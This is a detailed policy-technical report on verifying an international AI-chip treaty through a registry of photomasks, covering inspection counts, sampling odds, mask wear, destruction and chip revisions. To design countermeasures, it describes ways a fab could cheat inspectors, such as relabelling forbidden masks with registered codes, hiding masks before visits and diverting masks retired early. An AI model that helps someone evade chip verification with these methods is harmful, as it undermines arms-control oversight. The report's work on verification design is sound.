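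A false mask can therefore carry a registered code. Suppose a fab still has a registered mask set for a phone chip it has stopped making. A secret mask shop could write an AI processor's pattern on new plates and give each one the code of a phone mask. The scanners would accept them, and the run would be logged as ordinary phone chip production. The fab's database probably requires every code to be unique, as Wiesler and Mariano's does, so the operator would have to keep the genuine phone masks out of the system. The operator could store them elsewhere and bring them out for inspections.

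The corrections that Rogoff and colleagues describe might reveal the swap. The new plates would have slightly different errors from the old ones, so the operator would have to measure those errors and change the stored corrections. Inspectors should ask about any change that no repair or maintenance explains. But fabs adjust their machines for many honest reasons, so an unexplained change would not prove a swap on its own.

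Those small errors could also help tie the label to the plate. The mask shop could measure the exact positions of a few dozen features and file the results with the registry. A second plate with the same pattern would have slightly different errors, so a later measurement could show whether the plate in the fab was the one inspectors had checked. The serial number that the blank maker engraves would serve the same purpose more cheaply, but a forger could copy an engraving more easily than a set of random errors of a few nanometres.

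### Freezing the stores and counting the masks

An inspection would begin with a freeze on moving masks, because the operator could otherwise move hidden masks into a room that the inspectors had already counted. Scanners could finish the lots they were working on, but their masks would stay inside. Fabs already have software for blocking masks. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how GlobalFoundries uses "inhibits", which prevent a lot from using a particular mask on a particular scanner. The company introduced them to keep two copies of the same mask from ending up on one machine. Inspectors could ask for an inhibit on every mask, but they would also need to seal the doors of the mask stores, since the operator could lift the inhibits.

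Next, the inspectors would read the code on every plate. They should use their own reader, because the store's computer could just repeat the fab's list. The parts are commercially available. Fortrend, for example, offers mask-handling machines with optional readers for barcodes, T11 and T16 codes, printed text and radio tags. At 30 seconds per mask, one reader would need about 42 hours to read 5,000 masks, and four would need about ten and a half.

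The inspectors would then compare their count with the registry and the fab's database. Suppose the registry lists 5,160 masks for the fab. The inspectors find 5,000 in the stores and 110 in scanners and other machines, and outside repair companies confirm they have 45. Five masks are missing, which is as serious as finding five extra masks, because the missing ones could be in an undeclared fab.

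Some discrepancies would have innocent explanations. In Wiesler and Mariano's system, empty mask carriers get their own mask names, so the database can list more masks than the fab has. Some masks also belong to the scanner rather than to any chip design. The UCSB fab, for example, keeps a mask with alignment marks that all its users share. The registry would need entries for such masks too.

A mask with no code, or with a code that isn't in the registry, would show up in the count. The pattern checks are meant to catch false masks that carry registered codes.

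### The odds of finding a false mask

If *k* of *N* masks are false and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false mask is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The table gives this chance for 5,000 stored masks.

| False masks | 200 checks | 500 checks | 1,500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 56% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 28% | 57% | 94% |
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 30% |

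Sixty masks is roughly a complete set for a 16-nanometre process, and newer processes need more. Two hundred checks therefore make hiding a whole set very risky, but they are far too few if the cheater has replaced only eight masks, which could happen if the forbidden chip shared its other layers with a registered one. Four visits, each with a fresh sample, would raise the chance of finding at least one of the eight to about 73 percent, provided the false masks were in the stores every time.

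Inspectors could improve the odds by spreading the sample across designs. At 80 masks per set, 5,000 masks make about 62 sets, so checking three random masks from each set would take 186 checks. If the cheater had given 60 false masks the codes of a single phone chip, inspectors would find at least one about 99 percent of the time.

The cheater could respond by taking one code from each of 60 phone chips, which would lower the chance to about 90 percent. But then the exposure records would show the same wafers passing under masks for 60 different products. No legitimate chip is made that way, so the operator would also have to falsify the records of every exposure. The registry could check for this automatically by requiring all the masks used on a wafer to belong to one registered set (or to a declared combination of sets).

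The time needed depends on what the inspectors are looking for. If a full comparison with the registered data took three hours per mask, 200 masks would occupy one inspection machine for 25 days of continuous use. The fab needs those machines for its own work, so it would object. But inspectors could detect a mask for an entirely different chip by checking only a few tiles. If that took half an hour per mask, including loading, 200 masks would take just over four days. These times are assumptions, and the inspectorate should measure the real ones in a trial before the treaty sets the number of checks.

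Most of the fab could return to work long before the inspectors finished their checks. After completing the count, they would use a public source of random numbers to select the sample, lock those masks in sealed pods, and release the rest. They could start with the masks that the fab needed most urgently. Where a fab has copies of a mask, as GlobalFoundries does for some products, it could keep printing with one copy while inspectors examined another.

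### Masks removed before a visit

These odds hold only if the false masks are still in the stores when inspectors arrive. An operator with a day's notice could take them away and put the genuine phone masks back. The count would then be correct and every pattern check would pass.

Monitoring the exits would make it harder to smuggle masks out, but the precedents involve much larger objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. At former missile factories, inspectors could weigh and scan departing vehicles, but could not enter the trucks or the sites. Those checks suited missiles, which are hard to hide in a truck. A standard quartz mask measures 6 by 6 by 0.25 inches and weighs about 320 grams, so 60 masks weigh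 about 19 kg and an employee could carry out a few in a briefcase. Weighing vehicles would not detect them, and inspectors would have to scan bags as well as trucks.

The exit monitoring that Baker suggests focuses on AI chips, chipmaking machines and construction items. It could cover masks too, but masks often leave a fab legitimately for cleaning or repair, so guards would have to check each one against the registry. The operator could also avoid the exit checks by hiding the masks elsewhere on the site.

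The half-finished wafers are much harder to remove than the masks. An advanced chip spends weeks in the fab being built layer by layer, and a secret run of 1,000 wafers would fill 40 standard 25-wafer carriers. If the operator hid only the masks, inspectors could still sample the wafers, as Wasil and colleagues propose, and find AI processors in a lot that the fab had labelled as phone chips. Inspectors should therefore freeze the wafer stores at the same time as the mask stores.

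Inspecting at short notice would also help, because the fab would have to stop a run to remove the mask set in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that whistleblower programmes could help reveal a secret chip supply chain. Lithography staff might report hidden masks, since they would be well placed to notice if masks disappeared before every inspection.

### Seals, cameras and readers between visits

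Seals would be the cheapest improvement. Many masks in a large fab are for products it makes only occasionally. If 3,000 of the 5,000 masks could stay in a sealed store between visits, the fab could not print with them, and inspectors would only need to sample the other 2,000. With 200 checks, their chance of finding at least one of eight false masks in use would rise from 28 to 57 percent. But the fab would have to call an inspector, or someone else the inspectorate trusted, whenever it needed a sealed mask, so this would work poorly for a foundry with hundreds of small customers.

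Cameras could watch the doors of the mask stores and the places where pods enter the scanners. The 2025 draft treaty lists tamper-proof cameras as one way to monitor AI data centres, and the same equipment could work in a fab. A camera can't tell one closed pod from another, but it can count them. If it saw 41 pods arrive at a scanner and the fab's log showed 40, someone would have to explain the difference. Cameras would also show staff loading masks by hand, which E109 allows for alongside automatic delivery.

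An independent label reader on each scanner would give the inspectorate its own list of every mask loaded and the time it was loaded. With a separate count of the wafers entering the machine, inspectors could tell whether the fab had used a registered AI mask set more than it reported. The operator would no longer have sole control over the loading and exposure records. But the device would read only the label, so it would not detect a relabelled mask.

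A better device would also check the mask's pattern. Samsung Electronics' 2010 patent *Reticle discerning device, exposure equipment comprising the same and exposure method* describes a device in which a camera photographs the pattern and a computer compares the picture with a stored image before the scanner uses the mask. The device is meant to prevent mistakes, because masks look so alike that people struggle to tell them apart, and barcodes can be dirty or defective. An inspectorate could use it to check treaty compliance if it produced the stored images from the registered mask data and prevented the operator from accessing them.

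The camera would need only enough resolution to distinguish a phone chip from an AI processor. Like the sealed computer for screening designs, it could report only a match or a mismatch. Most importantly, it would check every mask the fab used instead of one in twenty-five. But it would have to be reliable. If a fab loaded 1,000 masks a day, an error rate of 0.1 percent would cause one false alarm a day, and inspectors might soon stop taking alarms seriously. The camera would also miss a change to a few transistors, so masks with required security features would still need a full comparison.

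An operator might show the camera a registered mask and then swap it for another one stored inside the scanner. The safest place for the sensor would be beside the wafer, where it could measure the light that is about to print the chip. That would require help from the scanner's maker, especially for EUV machines. A simpler precaution is to seal the scanner's service panels and check the masks in the machine after any opening, power cut or gap in the camera's record.

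## Mask wear, replacement and destruction

When a mask is missing from a fab's stores, the operator may say that it wore out. Inspectors will hear this often, since most masks eventually wear out. To judge the claim, they need to know how long such masks usually last and see what happened to the missing one.

### How DUV masks wear out

Chemical deposits and the cleaning that removes them cause most of the damage to DUV masks. The most common deposit is haze, a growth of tiny crystals, mostly ammonium sulfate. It forms when the scanner's light makes moisture, ammonia and sulfur compounds react on the mask. These chemicals come from cleaning residues, the pellicle's glue and the fab's air. Entegris, which sells clean storage for masks, explains in its case study *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention* that the reaction continues after the mask goes back to its pod. According to Semiconductor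 Digest's *Organic growth on pattern side of reticles*, the first defects are about 100 nanometres across and appear mainly near the mask's borders. They then grow larger and darker and spread into the chip area, and the fab has to clean the mask before the defects print onto wafers.

Haze is a poor measure of how much a fab has used a mask. Semiconductor Digest describes an organic kind that often appears after fewer than ten wafers and disappears permanently after about 10,000. Storage also greatly affects how quickly haze builds up. Around 2007 the Taiwanese chipmaker Inotera hoped to print 20,000 wafers before a mask needed cleaning. After trying pods filled with very dry air, it raised the target to 70,000, according to Entegris, which sold the pods.

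Each cleaning can remove a little of the pattern along with the haze. Graham and McDonald (2008), in *Photomask cleaning process improvement to minimize ArF haze*, list effects to control, including changes in line width and damage to the chrome and the thin helper shapes. Cleaning can also change how much light passes through phase-shift masks, which have a partly transparent coating that sharpens the image. The fab has to retire a mask when these changes exceed its limits.

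The light also damages the pellicle, and a damaged pellicle darkens the image. Semiconductor Digest's *Haze and sun for mask symposium* reported that this was the leading cause of returns of 193-nanometre masks in an annual survey by the industry consortium SEMATECH. Mask shops routinely fit new pellicles, but removing the old glue leaves sulfate on the plate, which makes more haze likely.

Static electricity can suddenly ruin a mask when a spark between two metal shapes melts their edges. Yield Management Solutions (2005), a trade magazine, advised fabs to monitor masks for this damage and for defects that move from areas where they are harmless to critical ones.

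Even so, DUV masks last a long time. Glen Scheid of the American memory chipmaker Micron said in 2024 that the company was getting hundreds of thousands of wafers from a single 193-nanometre mask (Semiconductor Engineering, *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV*).

### Why EUV masks wear out sooner

EUV masks need more frequent cleaning because they have worse protection. An EUV pellicle has to be extremely thin because the light passes through it twice, and it still absorbs enough light to slow production. It also fails quickly. Chen's *Mask Contamination* reports tests, published in 2025 by the Korean manufacturer S&S Tech, in which a metal silicide pellicle ruptured after five hours of exposure at 400 watts and a carbon nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours. Ezequiel Russell of Micron, which uses no EUV pellicles, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2025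 that nanotube pellicles survived fewer than 10,000 wafer exposures and could shatter inside the scanner.

Without a pellicle, particles land on the pattern, and published rates differ widely. According to Chen, SK hynix reported up to one new particle a day in 2015, ASML was aiming for one per 10,000 wafers in 2019, and Micron assumed one per 20,000 wafers in 2025. A particle can print the same defect in every exposure field, so if a chip fills the whole field, one particle in a critical place can ruin every copy. Memory chips tolerate such defects better because they have spare circuits.

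EUV light also breaks up traces of hydrocarbons and water in the scanner's vacuum. The water oxidises exposed surfaces, and the hydrocarbons leave carbon on them. Van Kampen (2016) gives a carbon growth rate of about 0.01 nanometres a day on the scanner's mirrors at a very low hydrocarbon pressure. This is only a rough guide for masks, which spend part of their time in storage. Fabs can clean the carbon off, but this adds to the number of times a mask is cleaned.

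Tests disagree about how many cleanings an EUV mask can survive. In *22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, George, Chen and colleagues from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Intel cleaned one mask repeatedly and compared its printed lines with those from an identical mask left alone. The toolmaker SUSS reports a test of its own process in *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks*, and Chen summarises results from Samsung and Micron.

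| Test by | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley and Intel | Soon after 2010 | No significant change after 22 cleanings, for lines 36 and 40 nm wide |
| SUSS | Undated | No change in line width over 50 cleanings; reflectivity changed by 0.04% per cleaning over 70 |
| Samsung | 2015 | Line width could change after as few as 10 cleanings |
| Micron | 2025 | Line width changed after one cleaning; some shapes printed noticeably worse after 10 |

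The Micron result is probably the best guide to today's masks, because Micron tested a newer absorber and more delicate shapes than the plain parallel lines in the Berkeley test. Chen also cites a 2025 study in which TSMC found that oxygen could pass through the mask's protective ruthenium layer during cleaning and make it peel. The industry once hoped masks would withstand far more cleanings, and *EUV Infrastructure* required over 100.

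If a fab cleans a mask every 20,000 wafers and retires it after ten cleanings, the mask prints about 200,000 wafers. Chen estimates that a busy fab would replace such a mask about twice a year.

### Requalification

Fabs inspect a mask when it arrives from the mask shop, to check for damage in transit, and then repeatedly while it is in use. *Best-practice evaluation-methods for wafer-fab photomask-requalification inspection tools* (2014) describes both stages for 20- and 14-nanometre logic masks. A fab would also want to inspect a mask after cleaning it or changing its pellicle, and whenever the same defect appeared in the same place on many chips.

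A fab can requalify a mask by inspecting it directly or by printing a wafer and inspecting that. *A Cost Model Comparing the Economics of Reticle Requalification Methods* (Bhattacharyya, Sutherland and colleagues, 2007) compares the two methods. Inspecting a printed wafer is useful for EUV masks because it shows which defects print. SPTS, which belongs to the inspection company KLA, lists KLA's Agera machines for this "print check". *Defect management for EUV without pellicles* describes fabs exposing special wafers, separate from their products, on which defects are easier to see.

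No single inspection interval suits every mask. Yield Management Solutions mentions a statistical method for planning inspections across all the layers of all the mask sets in production. Samsung Electronics applied in 2006 for a patent on forecasting haze from the total light a mask had received or its time in production. Treaty inspectors could use the same totals to check how many wafers the fab had printed. For EUV masks without pellicles, Chen says fabs might have to inspect about one wafer in every 100. More frequent checks catch a dirty mask sooner but leave less time for making chips.

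Test wafers complicate the count of exposures. If a fab used one test wafer per mask for every 100 production wafers, a run of 10,000 wafers would need 100 test wafers per mask, and an operator could try to pass off production wafers as tests. The registry can prevent this by counting any "test wafer" that is later exposed with the rest of the mask set as production, since a real test wafer needs only the pattern from the mask under test.

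If an inspection finds haze or a particle, the fab will normally clean the mask. If it finds a small flaw in the pattern, the mask needs repair by a machine that adds or removes material at that spot. Replacing the mask makes sense when the lines have changed across the whole plate, or when another cleaning would push them beyond the fab's limits. The registry should record the inspection result behind each decision, because otherwise an operator who wanted a spare plate could retire a good mask and order a new one.

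### How many chips one mask set can print

Suppose a fab uses one mask set for 10,000 wafers. About 65 chips fit on a wafer if each is slightly smaller than the exposure field, as the H100 is. If 60 percent of them work, the set produces

10,000 × 65 × 0.6 = 390,000 good chips.

By the estimate quoted earlier, 750 H100s are enough to reach the US licence threshold for a data centre, and this one run would produce 520 times that many.

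The run would also barely wear the masks. At one particle per 20,000 wafers, about 60% of the EUV masks would never need cleaning. If the fab used the set for the full 200,000 wafers, it would make 7.8 million good chips. Wear therefore can't limit hidden output, because a cheater would run short of scanner time or wafers long before the masks wore out.

Mask costs give inspectors a reason to question very small declared runs. SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) presents a cost model by the firm IC Knowledge in which a 7-nanometre mask set costs $10.5 million. In that model, a wafer costs 18 times as much when the set prints 100 wafers as when it prints 100,000. At 100 wafers, the masks alone cost $105,000 per wafer. A company might accept that for a prototype, but if it orders a full set for an established AI chip and reports only 100 wafers, inspectors should check the exposure records.

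### Whether replacement rates reveal hidden use

Printing more wafers means cleaning masks more often and eventually replacing more of them, so a fab that overbuilds should wear out its masks sooner than its reported production would. The effect is too small to reveal a run of 10,000 wafers. Suppose a fab reports printing 50,000 wafers a year with a set that includes 14 EUV masks, and secretly prints 10,000 more. If a particle lands on each mask once per 20,000 wafers on average, and the fab cleans the mask each time, it would expect 35 cleanings from the declared production and seven from the secret run. But particles land at random, and an honest fab would need 42 or more cleanings in about one year out of seven. A single mask can also withstand more than seven cleanings, so the fab might not order any additional replacements.

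That calculation assumes inspectors know the normal rate, but they don't. At 1,500 wafers a day, SK hynix's worst figure is 13 times Micron's. Experts also disagree about how much a pellicle helps. Semiconductor Digest reported that 33 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey thought EUV masks lasted at least three times as long with one. Semiconductor Engineering reported that 45 percent in that year's survey thought an EUV mask without a pellicle had less than 40 percent of the life of a 193-nanometre mask with one. A fab could explain almost any replacement rate by pointing to its pellicles or cleaning process.

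Inspectors could still compare each fab with its own history. If a fab doubled its output without reporting it, its cleanings would rise from about 35 a year to 70, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. The operator could falsify the cleaning log, but orders to outside suppliers for pellicles and replacement masks would be harder to hide. Replacement rates could support a suspicion of very large overbuilding, but inspectors need a direct count of exposures for anything smaller.

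Inspectors can sometimes disprove a claim about a mask by examining it. If the registry lists a mask as unused but its lines have thinned from repeated cleaning, somebody has used it, or at least handled it, without telling the inspectors. A mask in perfect condition is much weaker evidence that it is unused, since printing 10,000 wafers might leave no measurable trace.

Early retirement is a bigger danger than excess wear. A fab could declare an EUV mask worn out after five cleanings, even though the mask could print another 100,000 wafers, and then send it to an undeclared fab. Even a mask that really is worn out may still work well enough for a state that will accept a lower yield. The registry therefore has to track every mask until it is destroyed.

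### Copies, repairs and transfers

Each back-up copy needs its own exposure count as well as its own entry. Otherwise, the fab could log a secret run on the spare as part of the main mask's declared work. As a rule of thumb, a fab needs one copy for each scanner that must print the layer at the same time, plus one to use during cleaning. A fab that prints 100,000 wafers of an AI chip a year averages 274 a day. One scanner can handle that, so the fab needs two copies of the mask for each EUV layer. It should have to explain a third, though the reason could be as simple as a long wait for replacements. Spares should stay in sealed pods until the fab needs them.

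Repairs need closer attention when the treaty requires a security feature such as an off-switch, because a machine that can remove a defect from a wire could also cut the wire that carries the off-switch's signal. The fab should file the position of every repair, with images from before and after, and inspectors should compare those areas with the registered data. A repair doesn't change the registered data, so the mask can keep its commitment. Repair can also affect the mask's surface. *Repair processes on next generation EUV materials* (Chen, Weng et al., 2024) describes a plasma treatment that restores the surface so that cleaning after the repair succeeds. The mask should therefore pass a full requalification before it returns to production.

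Fitting a new pellicle can also bend a mask slightly, which changes the small position errors that could serve as its fingerprint. Cleaning should barely change them, because it thins each line from both sides and leaves the line's centre nearly still. Inspectors should measure the fingerprint again each time the pellicle changes, while a chain of records still ties the mask to its last measurement.

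A company with two declared fabs may have good reasons to move a mask between them. The sending fab should give notice and seal the mask in a case in front of an inspector. The receiving fab already inspects arriving masks for transport damage, so it could check the seal and the fingerprint at the same time. The mask's exposure count has to carry over to the receiving fab. If it restarted at zero, a company could use a transfer to erase the record of a secret run. If the mask doesn't arrive by a set deadline, both fabs should stop using the other masks in its set until someone finds it.

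### Storage and destruction

Some masks sit unused for years in case a customer orders more chips. Haze can keep growing on them even in a sealed store, so the seal should not interrupt the supply of clean, dry gas. An inspector should attend when the fab opens the store to check the masks. Inspectors should record each mask's exposure count and condition before sealing it and after taking it out.

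The treaty should limit how long a fab can store an AI chip's mask set without a declared order, perhaps to two years. After that, the fab would have to destroy the set or hand it to the inspectorate for safekeeping. An unused set has little value to an honest fab, but it could print 390,000 chips in a single run.

Destruction could go as follows:

1. The fab gives notice, states why it is retiring the mask and files the final exposure count.
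2. Inspectors read the serial number and check the fingerprint, to make sure that the plate is the registered one.
3. The fab crushes the plate or strips the whole pattern while they watch.
4. Inspectors weigh the fragments, or register the stripped plate as a recycled blank under its old number.
5. The registry closes the mask's entry but keeps its history.

The second step matters most, because the fab could otherwise destroy a relabelled substitute and keep the real mask. The third step has to cover the entire pattern because many small chips can share a mask, and a scratch through one chip's pattern would leave the others usable. Accidents need the same scrutiny, so a fab that says it dropped a mask should be able to produce fragments that together weigh roughly as much as the whole mask, including the piece with the serial number.

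Companies should have few objections to destroying old masks, because it also protects their designs. But a mask shop can write the same pattern again from the design files, so a treaty that bans a design would also have to control those files or, more realistically, rely on checks at the mask shop to catch a new set.

### Masks made before the treaty

On the treaty's first day, every fab will hold many unregistered masks. Each fab would need a deadline, perhaps six months later, for declaring all its masks and filing commitments to their data. After the deadline, any unregistered mask would be a violation, whatever its age. A fab that had lost the data for an old mask could scan the mask and register the scan. Inspectors could then recognise the mask, but they would still need the layout file or sample chips to learn what it printed.

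If checking a few tiles on each mask takes half an hour, as assumed earlier, one inspection machine would need 104 days of continuous work to check the entries for 5,000 masks. Inspectors should start with masks for advanced processes, then check those for older processes. The fab could keep using masks they haven't checked yet, as long as it logged each exposure and kept sample wafers.

Nobody could reconstruct the exposure counts of old masks with confidence. Fabs might hand over records, but mask wear varies too much for inspectors to confirm them. The registry should therefore start each count at the first inspection and treat all earlier chips as existing stock, which states would have to declare separately.

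The hardest case is a complete mask set that a state hides before the treaty starts. The set would not appear in any fab's inventory, and the shop that made it would have used the blanks before anyone began counting them. Inspectors could compare suppliers' past sales of EUV blanks with the masks they found, but years of rejects and discarded masks would make the comparison imprecise. If stored in dry, clean conditions, the set could stay usable for years. Inspectors would have the best chance of catching it when the state brought it into a declared fab to print with it, because the scanners' readers and cameras would detect masks that had no registry entry or didn't match the entry they were used under.

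## Revisions, derivative chips and shared masks

A registry is harder to design because masks and products do not match one to one. Companies revise most chips after testing the first ones, and the new version often reuses most of the old masks. A single mask can also carry four layers of one chip, or designs from twenty customers. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, but an outsider could not tell from those figures how many mask sets it used.

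### How often chips need new masks

Engineers simulate a chip thoroughly before tape-out, but some faults appear only in the finished silicon. If software can't work around a fault, the company needs a respin, a new version of the chip with some or all of its masks remade.

Nearly all custom chips now need a respin. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips had first silicon good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The survey had 320 such respondents, and Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly strong participation from projects on processors and AI accelerators, the chips most relevant to a treaty.

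The exact figure deserves some caution because five percent of 320 is only 16 people and Siemens sells software for finding design faults. The long-run trend is also uncertain because in 2024 Siemens began recruiting participants through a sample provider instead of industry lists, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against comparing exact values across that change. Siemens (2022) put first-time success at 24 percent that year and about 30 percent over the previous two decades. Even at 30 percent, seven projects in ten needed a respin, so a registry should expect at least two versions of most designs.

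The old masks remain a risk after a respin, because a fault that stops a company from selling a chip may not stop a state from using it. An AI processor with a broken power-saving mode would waste electricity but could still train models. If the fault was in a required off-switch, a cheater would prefer the old masks to the corrected ones. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that security and firmware problems have become more visible among the causes of respins, so inspectors should expect such faults.

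### Changing only the wiring

A fab forms a chip's transistors in the base layers, then the wiring in the metal layers above them. Remaking every mask is expensive, so designers try to fix faults by changing only the wiring.

Designers prepare for faults by scattering spare cells across the chip. *Novel Spare Cell Architecture* (Kumar, Saxena and colleagues, 2013) describes these as extra gates and storage circuits that do nothing in the first version. If a fault turns up, the designers use new wiring to connect nearby spare cells into the circuit. In a more flexible kind of spare cell, the wiring also determines the cell's function.

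A chip revision can change very few masks. *Engineering Change Order (ECO) Cell Architecture and Implementation*, a patent document, describes a cell meant to confine a fix to one or two mask levels. Eternal Learning's *Metal ECO flow*, an engineer's online tutorial, says such fixes usually change two to four masks out of about a hundred. That is a rough guide, and advanced processes may require changing more, since one dense metal layer can take several masks.

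Larger changes need new base layers as well. The electronics site 21ic gives the examples of an update to a large ready-made block and a change that affects hundreds of cells.

Fabs can also stop some wafers before adding the wiring, test the first finished chips, and complete the rest with corrected masks. Synopsys' *ECO Kits* advertises spare cells that need only contact and metal layers, so wafers held at the contact stage can be finished quickly. This saves an honest company weeks, but it leaves inspectors with wafers that don't yet belong to any version of the chip. Five hundred held wafers could become 32,500 large processors, so the registry should list them as stock and record the layer where the fab stopped.

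### Several products from one mask set

Some products differ only in what the manufacturer does after printing. Nvidia, for example, disables cores to make a cheaper graphics card. Other chips contain several complete designs. *Reducing the ASIC NRE*, a page by the custom chip maker Tekmos, describes merging a customer's designs into one circuit and choosing between them with a "bond option". The packaging company connects the chip differently for each product, but the masks stay the same.

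When several products are made from the same masks, a separate entry for each product would suggest that the fab owns masks that don't exist. The registry should have one entry for the printed design, list the products sold from it, and rate them all by the strongest version the masks allow.

Inspectors would then add the products together when comparing deliveries with exposures. If 1,000 wafers contain 65,000 processors, the company might sell 30,000 complete ones and 20,000 with parts disabled, and scrap the remaining 15,000. Counting only the complete processors would leave 35,000 chips unexplained. The packaging company's records matter too, because they show which product each chip became.

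### Two versions that share 72 masks

Suppose a company registers a chip with 80 masks. It later makes a second version that keeps 72 of them and replaces the other eight. The fab now has 88 masks, but if each version has its own list, the registry shows 160. An inspector who counted masks against those lists would think 72 were missing.

The more serious problem concerns the number of wafers. Suppose the fab reports 10,000 wafers of the first version and 6,000 of the second, while also printing a secret third version with eight unregistered masks. The shared masks would show the extra use:

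| Masks | Exposures expected from the reports (wafers per mask) | Actual use (wafers per mask) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 shared masks | 16,000 | 19,000 |
| 8 masks for version 1 only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 masks for version 2 only | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Versions 1 and 2 together, for each changed layer | 16,000 | 16,000 |

If the registry kept one total for each mask set, both totals would agree with the fab's reports. If it kept a total for each mask and grouped the masks by layer, it would show that the fab had exposed 3,000 wafers with the shared masks but not with either registered version of the changed masks. Those wafers could yield 195,000 full-size processors.

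The operator might say that the missing wafers were scrapped or are still waiting for their wiring. This could be true if the shared mask is used before the changed layers are printed, but not if it is used afterward, because a wafer can't receive its top layers with eight earlier ones missing. Inspectors should therefore compare the changed layers with a shared layer printed later, and use the earlier shared layers to check the stock of half-finished wafers.

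This comparison would fail if the operator gave the eight secret masks the codes of version 2's masks. The log would then show 9,000 wafers of version 2, and the operator could report that number. 200 random pattern checks have only a 28 percent chance of finding any of the eight false masks, so inspectors should also check every replaced mask in a new version.

The registry also has to specify which masks belong together. With two masks available for each of eight layers, the fab could combine them in 2^8 = 256 ways, only two of which are registered versions. A scanner that checked only whether each mask was registered would accept all 256. Most of the 254 unregistered combinations would produce broken chips, but a cheater might find one that produced working chips with a security feature disabled.

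A version tree handles revisions well. The first version is the root, and each later version names its parent and lists only the masks that changed. Commitments make it easy to confirm that the other layers are the same, provided the designer reuses their original commitments. A new commitment would use a new random number, so it would look different even if the layer were identical.

Comparing the commitments for the drawn layers and the masks also shows what kind of change took place:

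| Drawn layers | Mask data | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A back-up copy, or a replacement for a worn mask |
| Same | New | New settings in mask data preparation |
| New | New | A change to the design |
| New | Same | The mask team used the old release of the file |

Inspectors should look closely at a mask whose data changed while its drawn layers stayed the same. Fabs have legitimate reasons to adjust their optical corrections, but a mask team could claim a routine adjustment to hide a change that the designer never filed.

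### Which changes need a new review

The number of new masks is a poor measure of how much a revision matters. A fab might remake all 80 masks to suit a small process adjustment without changing what the chip does, while a single new metal mask could disable an off-switch.

New wiring could also make a chip much more powerful. A designer could register a chip with 500,000 multipliers but connect only 40,000 of them, then connect the rest in a "minor" revision. To prevent this, the screening software should count every multiplier in the transistor layers, connected or not.

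Spare cells are a smaller worry because they would be scattered among other circuits, and connecting them would take long, slow wires. But the designer should still have to declare how many there are. If 1 percent of the gates on a chip with 2.5 billion were spare, that would be 25 million gates. If a multiplier and its adder take about 500 gates, that is enough in theory for 50,000 multipliers, the limit suggested earlier for closer examination.

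A sensible procedure would rerun the screening software on every complete new version, however small the change. This would cost little once the software exists. Human examiners would step in under any of these conditions:

- The chip passes a treaty limit, or the number of multipliers rises noticeably.
- The change touches a security feature or its connections.
- The designer adds links to memory or to other dies.
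- The base layers change and the designer can't attribute this to the manufacturing process.

Examiners should compare each new version with the last one they fully reviewed, not with the version just before it. Otherwise a designer could add 2,000 multipliers in each of ten revisions and never make a change large enough to attract attention.

Revisions need quick review, because half-finished wafers may be waiting for the corrected masks. The mask shop could write the new masks during the review, and the fab could keep them sealed until it ended. A rejected revision would then waste only a few masks.

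Once the new version is in production, the fab should hand over or destroy the masks that only the old version used. In the example, destroying eight masks would make the first version impossible to print, even though 72 of its masks were still in daily use.

### Chips with the transistors already made

Gate arrays are an extreme case of metal-only changes. The manufacturer makes and stores generic wafers full of transistors, then adds custom wiring when a customer places an order. Tekmos describes one stocked base with blocks of memory, clock circuits, fast links and 256 pins. A customer whose design fits this base pays only for the wiring masks. Tekmos says the manufacturing cycle can take three to four weeks, compared with four months for a shared prototype run.

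The base masks reveal little about the final product, so a state could print base wafers openly and wire them as AI chips later. Gate arrays are normally slower and less compact than fully custom chips, so they are an unattractive way to build a leading AI processor. A base with ready-made multiplier arrays would be a more serious concern. The registry should classify any base by the most powerful chip it could be wired to become, as it would for programmable logic.

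The wafers also need tracking if they leave the fab. The lowest metal layers of an advanced chip are very fine, so a secret site that received wafers without any wiring would still need advanced scanners. If the declared fab had already printed those layers, the site could finish the chip with much older equipment. The record for each shipment of unfinished wafers should therefore include the last layer printed and the factory that will complete the wafers.

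Such shipments have legitimate uses. *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle* (Wong and Omid-Zohoor, 2026) describes a US service for researchers adding new kinds of memory, sensors or optical parts on top of ordinary TSMC circuits. Every project must include this extra processing, which can take place at universities or other companies.

### Who puts together a shared mask

Companies that need only a few prototypes can share a mask set, an arrangement called a shuttle. The resulting wafer, called a multi-project wafer, carries a copy of each customer's design in every exposure field. Europractice, a European organisation that arranges these runs, says in *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* that sharing can cut the cost of a prototype run to 10 or even 5 percent of what it would otherwise be.

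Shuttles are available on the newest processes. According to its *CyberShuttle* page, TSMC offers up to ten runs a month, on processes from 0.5 micrometres to 2 nanometres. Intel has a similar programme for its leading processes. So a registry can't exempt shared masks on the grounds that they carry only old or simple chips.

For the April 2026 run on the 16-nanometre process, Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) asked customers to reserve a place by 23 December and send a trial file by 11 March. The final file was due on 5 April, two days before tape-out, and Europractice expected to ship the chips on about 4 July. Inspectors could not review twenty designs in two days, but they could screen the trial files in March and then check what had changed.

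A chip's designer may never have the complete layout. If the design includes blocks from other companies, those vendors send them to a TSMC team, which merges them into the file. Europractice asks for these designs two weeks early, partly because merging several blocks raises the risk of errors. The designer can't make a commitment to a file it doesn't have, so TSMC would have to file the commitment to the final layout after the merge. The designer and each vendor would file commitments to their own parts, and the inspectorate could then check that the merged layout contained nothing else.

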